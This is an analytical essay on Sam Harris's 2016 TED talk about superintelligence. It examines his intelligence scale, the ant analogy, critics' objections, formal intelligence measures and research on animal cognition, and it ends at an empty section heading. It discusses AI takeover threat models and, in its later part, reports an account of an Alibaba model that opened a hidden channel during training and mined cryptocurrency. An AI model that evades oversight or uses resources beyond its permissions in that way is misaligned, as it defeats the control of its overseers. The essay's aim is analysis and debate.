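# Sam Harris's 2016 TED talk on AI: the intelligence scale from chickens to von Neumann and the comparison of humans to ants

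## What Harris argued in the talk and how it was received

*Can we build AI without losing control over it?* is a 14-minute talk on the dangers of artificial intelligence that Sam Harris gave in June 2016 at TEDSummit, a TED conference in Banff, Canada. Harris came to AI from outside the field. He is an American writer with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a neuroscience doctorate from UCLA, known for *The End of Faith* and other books on religion and morality, and for the podcast *Making Sense*, then called *Waking Up*.

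Harris argued that people will very probably build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could destroy humanity without bearing it any ill will. He used two images to illustrate this. One is a line of intelligence with a chicken low on it, ordinary people further up, the mathematician John von Neumann above them, and a long empty stretch beyond him. The other compares people to ants on a building site. Both concern superintelligence, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

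TED released the video that autumn. On 7 October, Tucker Davey (2016) called it "recently released" in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. TED's page for the talk has since recorded at least 6,197,515 views.

### The course of the argument

Harris began with the audience's emotional response to the dangers of AI. He said nobody would enjoy a talk that convinced them their grandchildren would starve in a global famine, but that "death by science fiction" is fun. He shared that reaction and considered it part of the danger.

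Harris then described two possible futures as doors. Behind the first, progress in computer hardware and software stops for good. Intelligence and automation are so valuable that Harris could think only of catastrophes that would cause this, such as a full-scale nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, though he jokingly added Justin Bieber becoming president. Behind the second, progress continues until machines are smarter than their makers and start to improve themselves. Humanity then risks what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which this self-improvement escapes the control of the people who started it. Harris's two options leave out a deliberate halt. Many governments have banned human reproductive cloning without a catastrophe forcing them to. Whether they could do the same with something as useful as AI is a hard question, and Harris passed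 over it with the remark that there is "no brake to pull".

He then argued that danger is less likely to come from robot armies, as in films, than from machines so much more competent than people that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". He compared this to how people treat ants. People do not hate ants and will step over them on the pavement, but builders kill them "without a qualm" when they are in the way of a new building. A machine whose goals conflicted with people's interests might treat them with similar disregard, without ill will and whether or not it was conscious.

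Harris argued that anyone who doubts superintelligence is possible must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. He considered this slightly more than an assumption, because narrow programs already beat people at particular tasks and the brain, which is made of atoms, has general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains. The second is that people will keep improving their machines. He said the pace doesn't matter, "we just need to keep going," and he expected people to do so because they want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to understand economics and climate better.

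Endless improvement does not guarantee that machines will pass human level, because a quantity can grow forever and stay under a ceiling. If you add a quarter to a half, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the total never reaches one. Machines will pass human level only if the gains do not shrink in this way, or if the ceiling lies above us. The human brain proves that physics permits human-level intelligence, but not that the methods engineers are improving will get there. For anything above human level, Harris also needed his third assumption, that humanity does not stand on a peak of intelligence, or probably anywhere near one. He called this "the crucial insight".

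Harris showed what he called the spectrum of intelligence on the screen. His candidate for the smartest person who ever lived was von Neumann, who did founding work in game theory and computing and astonished the best physicists and mathematicians of his day. Next came "you and me", and then a chicken. The audience laughed, Harris said "Sorry, a chicken", and the chicken moved to a different position. The move is explicit in the talk's Japanese subtitles, which put a chicken "here" and then, after an apology, "here". Harris added that there was no reason to make the talk more depressing than it needed to be. The joke makes sense if the chicken first appeared uncomfortably close to "you and me" and then moved farther away.

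Harris could move the chicken because nothing fixed its place. The slide assumes that all minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. Few people who accept that would dispute the order of the three, but the gaps between them have no unit, and Harris cited no measurement for them. The gaps matter to his argument. If the chicken is far away and von Neumann is close to the rest of us, the whole human range is a short stretch that a machine might cross quickly. If the three are evenly spaced, a machine would seem to have a long way to go from ordinary human intelligence to genius. The order alone is enough to support the claim that there is room above von Neumann, but the claim that a machine might stand to us as we stand to a chicken requires comparing distances.

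Harris thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that the spectrum of intelligence extends much further than people imagine. The only reason he gave was speed. He said circuits run about a million times faster than neurons, so even a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would surpass its makers.

Harris argued that even a perfectly safe superintelligence could bring extreme inequality and unemployment. Even a rumour of one could push rival powers towards war, he said, because a six-month lead might be decisive. He also doubted that brain implants would keep people and machines together, because building the machine alone looks easier than building it and completing the neuroscience.

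Harris offered no solution. He called for something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. He warned that there may be only one chance to get the starting conditions right for a machine that can change itself.

### Two arguments in one talk

The three assumptions support the conclusion that people will build superintelligence unless something interrupts them. Davey's summary for the Future of Life Institute presents them as reasons to think superintelligence is inevitable. Harris also concluded that superintelligence could destroy us, but supporting that conclusion requires knowing something about the machine's goals, which none of the three assumptions covers. A listener can accept that intelligence is information processing, that progress will continue and that von Neumann is nowhere near the top of the scale, and still expect a machine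 far more intelligent than he was to do what its makers ask.

The missing premise appears in the ant passage, just before Harris listed the three assumptions. It is that the machine's goals will differ from ours at least slightly, and that even a slight difference can be ruinous when the gap in competence is large enough. Harris asserted both parts without defending either at any length. He was also imprecise about how strong the conclusion was. The ant comparison shows at most that machines "could" treat us with disregard, but near the start he had said it was very difficult to see how the gains in AI "won't destroy us or inspire us to destroy ourselves".

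Émile P. Torres, a philosopher then writing as Phil Torres, defended the premise more fully in Motherboard, the technology site of Vice. Torres distinguished means from motive, since a superintelligence able to destroy humanity would not necessarily want to. Torres defined intelligence as the ability to find and use effective means to an end, so a cockroach that dodges a broom has some, and people who decide to go to the moon and then go have more. Intelligence in this sense confers power, but goals are hard to specify. Programmers would have to express a notion like happiness in terms a computer can work with, and philosophers do not agree on which values to express. A machine told to maximise the well-being of sentient creatures, which Harris himself regards as the highest moral good, might replace humanity with a warehouse of brains in a blissful simulation. One told to collect as much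 solar energy as possible might cover all land with panels. Torres concluded that unless the machine's goals "almost completely align" with ours, it could wipe us out for the same reason builders wipe out ant colonies.

This is better than what the talk offers. On Torres's definition, the step from intelligence to power is nearly a tautology, since being good at finding effective means is a large part of what power is. It is still an open question whether AI companies are building and improving intelligence in that sense. The claim about near-complete alignment rests on imagined cases in which someone gives a machine one goal, the machine takes it literally, and nobody gets to correct it.

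Harris returned to the premise ten years later in a conversation with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Sam Harris (2026) argued that there must be more ways to build superintelligent AI that is unaligned than aligned, so the idea of getting it right by chance "seems far-fetched". The number of possible designs settles little by itself, since there are also far more ways to build an aircraft that crashes than one that flies, and engineers do not choose among them at random. But Harris was describing the case where nobody has worked out the principle by which to align such a system. The dispute is then about how good the methods of training and checking AI systems are, which the intelligence scale cannot settle.

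### Where the scale came from

The intelligence explosion and the line of intelligence both predate Harris's talk. In 1965 Good, a British stationician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good's paper therefore included intelligence above the cleverest human, but it didn't place animals below. It also included the premise about goals, saying that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

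The intelligence scale with animals on it goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein fall almost on the same spot. Bostrom used the same contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that an AI that has taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's soon afterwards, with little warning, because the two are so close. He showed the scale to a TED audience in March 2015, fifteen months before Harris spoke. Harris's version replaced Einstein with von Neumann, the village idiot with the people in the room, and the mouse and chimpanzee with a chicken.

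Harris had already used parts of this argument in a podcast with the physicist David Deutsch. The transcript, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), is dated August 2016, but Deutsch mentions that it is December, which puts the conversation in 2015, half a year before the talk. Harris said he had only recently become very interested in AI and had found Bostrom's book very interesting. He suggested that a superintelligent alien who tried to explain everything knowable to us might get no further than a person teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Later he worried that a self-improving AI would stand to us as we stand to "chickens or chimps". He also used the figure of 20,000 years of thinking in a week. When he asked Deutsch to name the smartest person who ever lived, Deutsch chose Richard Feynman, while Harris cited von Neumann as the model of "raw brain power".

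The chicken comparison is clearer in Harris's December conversation with Deutsch than on the slide in the talk. In the conversation, the chicken represents a mind to which some things cannot be explained, however patient the teacher. Deutsch rejected the comparison outright because people, unlike chickens, can in principle understand anything that any mind can. He was closer to Harris on the danger. When Harris pressed the point, Deutsch agreed that no deep principle of computation prevents people from building a disastrous AI. He thought that preventing it depends on human culture, which might fail. Deutsch could deny the scale and still concede part of the risk because the two arguments are separate.

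### "Probably 50 or 100 years away"

In 2016 the reassurance Harris heard most often from AI researchers was that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years off. He quoted, without naming him, Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called the appeal to time "a total non sequitur". Nobody knew how long it would take to build superintelligence or how long it would take to learn to build it safely, and both matter. If learning to build it safely takes 60 years, 50 years' notice is ten years too short. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation warns humanity to get ready for its arrival in 50 years. Harris thought nobody would just count down the months.

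Harris was right that a distant date doesn't show the danger is unreal, but "non sequitur" overstates the point, because the date does affect what to do this year. Safety research may go better once there are real systems to study, and money spent on a remote risk is not available for a near one.

The dates are now much less reassuring than they were in 2016. The Motherboard article cited a survey in which AI experts gave superintelligence a very good chance of arriving by 2075, and a tenth of them said it could arrive by 2022. On 1 October 2026, Radio Open Source's *AI Apocalypse?* opened by saying that leading AI scientists had spent the summer arguing about "how soon, in the next 10 years," their work might wipe out human life. A radio introduction isn't a forecast, but this one would have seemed odd in 2016.

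The change has also led people to worry about AI, but through the reasoning Sam Harris rejects. Tristan Harris told him that he had gone to a conference in 2015 where people were worrying about AI, and had not taken the risk seriously "because we were nowhere close to those capabilities". Calls from people inside the AI companies in January 2023 changed his mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the methods behind today's systems, became alarmed, as Sam Harris understands it, when the time horizon "suddenly collapsed". Sam Harris still finds this a non sequitur, since in his view Hinton had learned nothing new about whether alignment is a problem. So the objection has faded because people stopped believing its dates, though many still accept the inference behind it, that a distant danger can wait.

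### Critics, and Harris since the talk

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this reasoning. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski challenged the premises of Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence*, an October 2016 talk on the site Idle Words. The writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence forms a single line. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a guest of Michael Shermer in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

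Harris has kept returning to the subject. In September 2025 Harris (2025) interviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the podcast episode before that of 20 November 2026 had "AI Takeover Odds" in its title. He looked back at the TED talk in a conversation with Tristan Harris, released in April 2026 as *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. He remembered opening the talk with the problem that the subject is fun to think about, and he thought the problem remained. After Tristan Harris described an AI model at the Chinese company Alibaba that, during training, opened a hidden channel to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency, Sam Harris remarked that such examples "produce laughter as much as anything else".

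Sam Harris claimed some vindication, saying that once you see that machines can be intelligent, you should expect deception, manipulation and intermediate goals that nobody foresaw. This time he used speed to convey what it would be like to face a superior mind, asking Tristan Harris to imagine having two weeks to prepare each reply. He was also less hopeful than in 2016, when he had wanted a Manhattan Project. He now wondered whether an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best case, because it could get the United States and China to negotiate.

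Harris has also changed his mind about how to persuade people. He still sees alignment as the largest and most frightening problem, but he conceded that it sounds like science fiction to most people. He now thinks it is easier to start with an AI that does exactly what its owners want, and ask what happens to everyone whose labour it replaces.

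## Arguments about whether minds can be ranked on one line

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks intelligence does not fall on a single line like the one on Harris's slide. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in 2017 on his site, The Technium, he named Harris, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark and Bill Gates as very smart people who believed in a coming takeover by superhuman AI. He thought there was no evidence for this idea. He wrote that people who believe it treat intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from a small animal to a genius and could keep rising.

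Part of Kelly's case comes from evolution. He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis to the old picture of species on a ladder with humans at the top. The chart puts the earliest life at the centre of a disc and every living species on the rim, because all of them descend from equally long lines of survivors. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence either. That doesn't follow, because species with equally long lines of ancestors can still differ in mental ability, as cockroaches and people do.

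Kelly's other point is harder to dismiss. If intelligence were one quantity, somebody should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody can. Zoologists measure many kinds of thinking and have no common measure for them all. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Harris can accept all this, because we can be confident that a person outranks both an octopus and a parrot without knowing which of those two ranks higher. Squirrels' better memory for acorns also hasn't given them power over people.

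To answer Harris, Kelly needs the stronger claim that no single machine will do everything better than humans do. He argued from engineering trade-offs, saying that a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well, and that after 200 years of industry no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A Swiss army knife has to fit in a pocket, while a toolbox has room for a good knife and a good saw. A computer system, which can be larger than a brain, can likewise hold many specialised programs and choose among them.

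Kelly also asked what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". He pointed out that temperature, space and speed are finite, and inferred that reason is too. But a finite scale can still be long, just as the Sun is much hotter than a kettle even if temperature has a maximum. Harris's argument needs only some room for intelligence above von Neumann's, and Kelly grants that room for separate abilities, such as a calculator's arithmetic. Kelly's own list of minds superior to ours begins with a human mind that answers faster. He is right, though, that Harris offered no evidence of how much room there is.

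### How much each task counts

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against ranking minds on one line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and say it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To turn that into one score, someone has to divide thinking into tasks, decide how much each task counts, measure performance and combine the results. They argue that nobody can do the first two steps without making arbitrary choices, so for any model that scores a system, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

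Two made-up tasks are enough to show the problem. In the last two columns, each mind's score is a weighted average of its results.

| | Task A | Task B | A counts 0.7, B counts 0.3 | A counts 0.3, B counts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 | 20 | 69 | 41 |
| Human | 50 | 60 | 53 | 57 |
| Chicken | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The machine leads by 69 to 53 under the first weighting, and the human by 57 to 41 under the second. If the tasks count equally, they tie at 55. The scores are already exact and the disagreement is about the weights, so more accurate testing wouldn't settle which is more intelligent. The chicken comes last whatever the weights are. The human dominates it, meaning the human is at least as good at every task considered and better at some.

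If engineers raise the machine's score on task B from 20 to 65, the machine dominates the human and ranks higher whatever weights we give the tasks. So Harris needs only machines that dominate us, or that are better than us at the abilities that confer power, such as planning, persuasion and inventing new technology, rather than a complete ranking of minds.

The second condition is more realistic, because a single exception is enough to break strict dominance. For example, people no longer dominate squirrels if acorn-finding is added to the list of tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows exceptions, since it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains of interest. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, depicts a superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains. Someone could still rank humans higher by giving nearly all the weight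 to the other three, but this would be little comfort unless people could use those three to stay in control.

A mind's power also depends on its means of affecting the world. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, observes that Stalin could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and that he couldn't have done so with the same brain in Switzerland. Snakes have tiny brains, but their venom kills about 100,000 people a year. Humans' far greater intelligence reduces that danger but doesn't eliminate it, and a superintelligence with no way to affect the world would be harmless.

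Peter Hankins, who writes the blog Conscious Entities, objected to Harris's scale soon after TED released the talk. In *It's not Intelligence* (2016), he divided what Harris called intelligence into computation, inventiveness and agency, the capacity to have desires and plans of one's own. He argued that a machine can have some of these without the others. If machines without agency can calculate and invent, people can use them as tools, and a rebellious machine has no natural advantage. This is a useful correction to the slide, which compares a machine with an unaided person. But people still have to understand and approve what their tools produce, and a machine acting for itself could skip that step.

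Hankins also thought AI was "still at zero" on agency. That is hard to reconcile with Tristan Harris's account of an Alibaba model that began mining cryptocurrency during training. Hankins might call this an imitation of agency, but as a reader replied under his post, imitating agency is enough to make a machine a threat.

Rejecting the single line doesn't make AI safer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything. But they warn sceptics against reading too much into the errors. An image classifier can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, and people are fooled by optical illusions, but neither failure on its own disproves general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who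 warns that people who expect to see a humanlike machine before superintelligence arrives may be caught off guard. A machine could become dangerous without ever being at the point Harris marked "you and me".

The choice of weights matters little if systems that are good at one task are usually good at the others, because most sensible weightings will then put them in the same order. Otherwise, a single score leaves out most of what we would want to know.

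### A formula for intelligence

The most serious attempt at one scale for all minds is *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They started from a definition close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

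Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to those actions with observations and rewards. Examples are chess and a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means we add up the results for all the environments, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

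Each environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On their measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low intelligence, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than Deep Blue.

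Nobody can use the formula as it stands to rank a chicken, a person and a machine. No program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), describe the measure as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. The weights also heavily favor simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

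A more basic difficulty is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or technically on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a change of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10^30.

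Hutter later helped show how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment in which one first move leads to the maximum reward forever and another to none, and chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first move is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, however clever it is afterwards. With similar constructions, they could place AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, near the bottom of the scale and an agent that does nothing near the top. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

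These choices are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. A defender of the scale could reply that every sensible reference machine would put people above chickens, but nobody has found a principled test of which machines are sensible. The seemingly objective scale therefore has the same problem as the table with two tasks, except that the choice of reference machine now sets the weights.

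Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If a person seems to dominate a chicken, there is still some situation in which the two would act differently. An environment can be constructed that leads up to that situation, then gives full reward forever to any agent that does what the chicken does and nothing to any other. The chicken does better than the person in that environment, so dominance makes sense only for a limited set of tasks. This is a small concession for Harris, because his worry is about the real world, where a single choice doesn't earn unlimited rewards.

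### Could a superintelligence have thoughts we can't?

David Deutsch objects to Harris's scale because he thinks that, although minds differ in ability, no mind could be to us what we are to chickens. His argument relies on the universality of computation, which means that any ordinary computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can transform information in any way that any other computer can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, states the assumption behind this, the physical Church–Turing thesis. It holds that anything a physical system can compute can also be computed by a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Nobody can prove the thesis, but it fits known physics. If it is true, a superintelligence might compute things faster than we can, but it could not compute anything that a Turing machine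 cannot.

In his conversation with Harris, Deutsch used this to explain why a chicken cannot learn quantum computation. He argued that its neurons are about as fast as ours, so it must lack memory or the right knowledge, including the knowledge of how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is big enough to hold that knowledge. If surgeons could implant the knowledge neuron by neuron, which he thought would be immoral, the chimpanzee would in effect become a person.

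Harris replied that this would mean humans had only just "crossed the finish line into infinity". He asked Deutsch to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. They would never have discovered computation and would be shut out of everything that depends on it. Deutsch rejected the premise because he thinks IQ is a kind of knowledge and depends on culture. Harris insisted that even if computation is universal, minds below some lower bound must be closed to certain truths. Deutsch answered "Yes, but" and said that the limit probably isn't in the hardware. He said that for most of human existence, people had the capacity for science but didn't use it, because their culture was wrong.

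Deutsch conceded that machines could have more memory and speed than we do, but thought people could share in both, as they already do with writing and computers and might one day do with brain implants. This is a larger concession than it seems, because differences in speed can be huge. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program, but at one step a second a billion steps take nearly 32 years, while a modern processor needs less than a second. Kelly similarly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that all computation is equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, and that no real computer has unlimited amounts of either. He uses this to argue that silicon minds won't think like ours, but it also limits how much reassurance Deutsch can offer, since being able to understand something eventually is of little use against a rival who already understands it.

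The argument from universality also has a gap. If a chimpanzee's brain could run the right program, as Deutsch guesses, then chimpanzees differ from us mostly in software. Universality doesn't rule out better software that would put another mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Deutsch rules it out because he thinks there is only one threshold, the ability to create explanations, and that any mind past it differs from ours only in knowledge, speed and memory. That may be true, but it is a theory of creativity and does not follow from the theory of computation.

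### Speed and steady progress

In the talk, Harris gave speed as his reason for expecting minds far above ours. A machine that thinks a million times faster than we do would get through about 19,200 years of human thinking in a week, a figure he rounded to 20,000. This argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because a copy of a person that thinks faster and is otherwise identical is at least as good at every mental task and better at any with a deadline. But speed alone doesn't produce the gap between a person and a chicken, since a chicken that thought a million times faster still wouldn't learn quantum computation.

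Hankins doubts that thought speeds up with the hardware. He wrote that after 20 years of vastly faster computers, people still wait for their word processors to finish. He added that neurons may already be close to a natural optimum, and suggested first building a robot a million times faster than a cheetah, then returning to the brain. The word processor is a weak example, since programmers used much of the extra speed to add features. But Hankins is right that switching speed is not the same as thinking speed, because billions of neurons work at the same time, and how fast a machine thinks also depends on how many operations each thought takes.

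Kelly argues that even very fast thought would leave much of science slow. Cells would take just as long to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and someone has to check them against the real thing. If a year-long project is half thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, a millionfold increase in the speed of thought cuts the thinking to 16 seconds, but the project still takes six months. If the waiting took up only 1 per cent of the year, the project would go about 100 times faster. Kelly accepts that AI will greatly accelerate discovery. His objection applies much less to mathematics, programming and planning, which involve little waiting.

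It is also weaker against the case that worried Harris. He asked Deutsch to imagine AIs as teenagers who could scheme for 20,000 years while their parents lived through a week. Deutsch answered that the teenagers would be one year ahead before they were 20,000 years ahead, and people could then adopt their better ideas and talk them out of the worse ones. Harris objected that the whole process might take hours. Deutsch thought that implausible because he expected slower versions to come first, along with brain add-ons that would let people keep up.

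Harris's claim that we only have to keep going fails if the gains shrink as fast as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because their total never passes 1. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 1 after three gains and eventually passes any level.

Kelly complained that nobody could show him evidence of AI getting exponentially smarter. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote back that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But Harris said the pace doesn't matter, so steady progress is enough for his argument. Steady progress will pass any fixed level, as long as people can keep increasing the computation exponentially and the levels don't run out.

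### Whether a computer can be intelligent at all

All of these disputes take for granted the first of Harris's three assumptions, that intelligence is information processing in a physical system. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the idea that engineers could reproduce intelligence in a computer. In their 2022 chapter, *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they complain that Harris never asks what intelligence is. They define it as a capacity to act appropriately in new situations, suddenly and without training, and argue that computers will never have even the intelligence of crows or rabbits.

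They reason that a brain is a complex system. It keeps changing and producing new elements, depends on its surroundings, and never settles into equilibrium. It is also chaotic, so differences too small to measure can change what it does later. They argue that mathematicians can model only a few repeating patterns in such a system, such as sleeping and waking. Since a computer runs only algorithms, and every algorithm is a piece of mathematics, they conclude that no computer can reproduce what the brain does.

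William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to the longer version of this argument, which appears in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he objects that they show only what current mathematical methods can't do, without proving that other methods can't exist. He also thinks they set AI the wrong goal. In his view, engineers don't have to copy every detail of how a brain works, as long as their system performs the same functions, within the range of human ability and with human imperfections.

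In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) argues that failing to copy one person's brain exactly doesn't prevent anyone from building a new system with human-level intelligence. He compares this to weather forecasting, where forecasters can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land but can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon adds that people cope with storms and stock markets by using rough approximations, and that artificial neural networks show several features of complex systems, especially during training.

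These replies seem right that exact prediction is the wrong test. If a brain is chaotic, a duplicate with slightly different starting conditions would soon behave differently from the original but be no less intelligent. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, some program can compute whatever the brain computes. The thesis doesn't establish how to find that program or whether it would run fast enough to be useful.

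## What measurements of animals, people and AI systems show

For about a century, psychologists have studied whether people who do well at one mental task usually do well at others. The answer determines how much the choice of weights matters when the tasks are combined into a single score. Psychologists give many people the same tests and calculate how much of the variation in scores could be explained by one number per person, called the general factor, or g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review that covers people and other animals, reports that g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in humans. It also predicts school achievement, job performance and survival better than specific abilities do on their own.

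The percentage depends partly on how many tests there are. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With ten tests, a share of 40 per cent means a correlation of about 0.33, so many people can still be good at one thing and bad at another. Five uncorrelated tests still give a share of 20 per cent. Results from small sets of tests, which most animal studies use, therefore look more impressive than they are.

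### Mice, apes and birds

The best evidence for a general factor within an animal species comes from mice. In one study that Burkart and colleagues review, Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through a maze and telling smells apart. One factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. That is close to the human figure, but with five tasks, an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.23 is enough to produce it. More persuasively, Wass and colleagues found that mice that scored higher on the general factor also did better on two tests of reasoning, one of which required working out what a new item meant by ruling out the others.

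The results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and did not find a general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 tasks from nearly the same set to 99 chimpanzees and did find one. They got similar results when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The general factor is well established in people, so its absence among the children suggests that the tasks were flawed or don't suit two-year-olds. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) points out that a low correlation between two tasks may only mean that they measure an animal's ability imprecisely.

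Tests can also suggest a general ability that an animal doesn't have. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a 2022 study of a wild bird, points out that several tasks may all depend on one narrow skill, such as learning to associate a signal with food. An animal with that skill would do well on all of them and seem to have a general ability. Most bird species that researchers have tested show a general factor, but song sparrows show two separate factors, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

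Even a reliable general factor may not correspond to anything in the animal's mind. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a reply to the review, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and say that it doesn't justify conclusions about how the mind works. Arden and Zietsch (2017) object in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, though Arden had helped find a general factor in 68 border collies. Positive correlations can arise without any general ability if separate skills help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

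Harris's slide compares species, so differences between species are more relevant to it. Among primates, some species do seem to do better than others across a range of abilities. Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates and found that a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings. The great apes ranked above all the others. Reader and colleagues instead used published reports of what 62 primate species do, such as inventing new behaviour, using tools and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in their five measures, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the measures.

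In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici and colleagues analysed how 99 animals from seven primate species did on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species are too close in ability for a general factor to show, especially in individual animals' scores, which are noisier than species averages. If they are right, a single scale works only for species that are far apart in ability.

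This moderately supports Harris, because he compared minds that are very far apart. But by 2017 researchers had made these comparisons only among primates and among birds. They had not put a chicken and a person on the same scale, or an octopus and a gorilla, the comparison Kevin Kelly demanded.

Chickens seem to be cleverer than their place on the slide suggests. In *Thinking chickens*, Marino (2017) reviews research on their self-control, social learning and other abilities, and concludes that they are as cognitively complex as most other birds and mammals "in many areas". Marino works at an animal advocacy centre, but two biologists at Linköping University, Garnham and Løvlie (2018), also describe chickens as socially and cognitively sophisticated in *Sophisticated Fowl*. If Harris had added a typical mammal to the slide, it might have gone next to the chicken, with both still far from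 humans.

Animals also beat people at some tasks. Bats interpret sonar better than we do, partly because they have the right senses for it. At Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu did better than university students at remembering the positions of numerals that appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second. But Ayumu had practiced far more, and people who trained for the task later caught up.

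### The width of the human range

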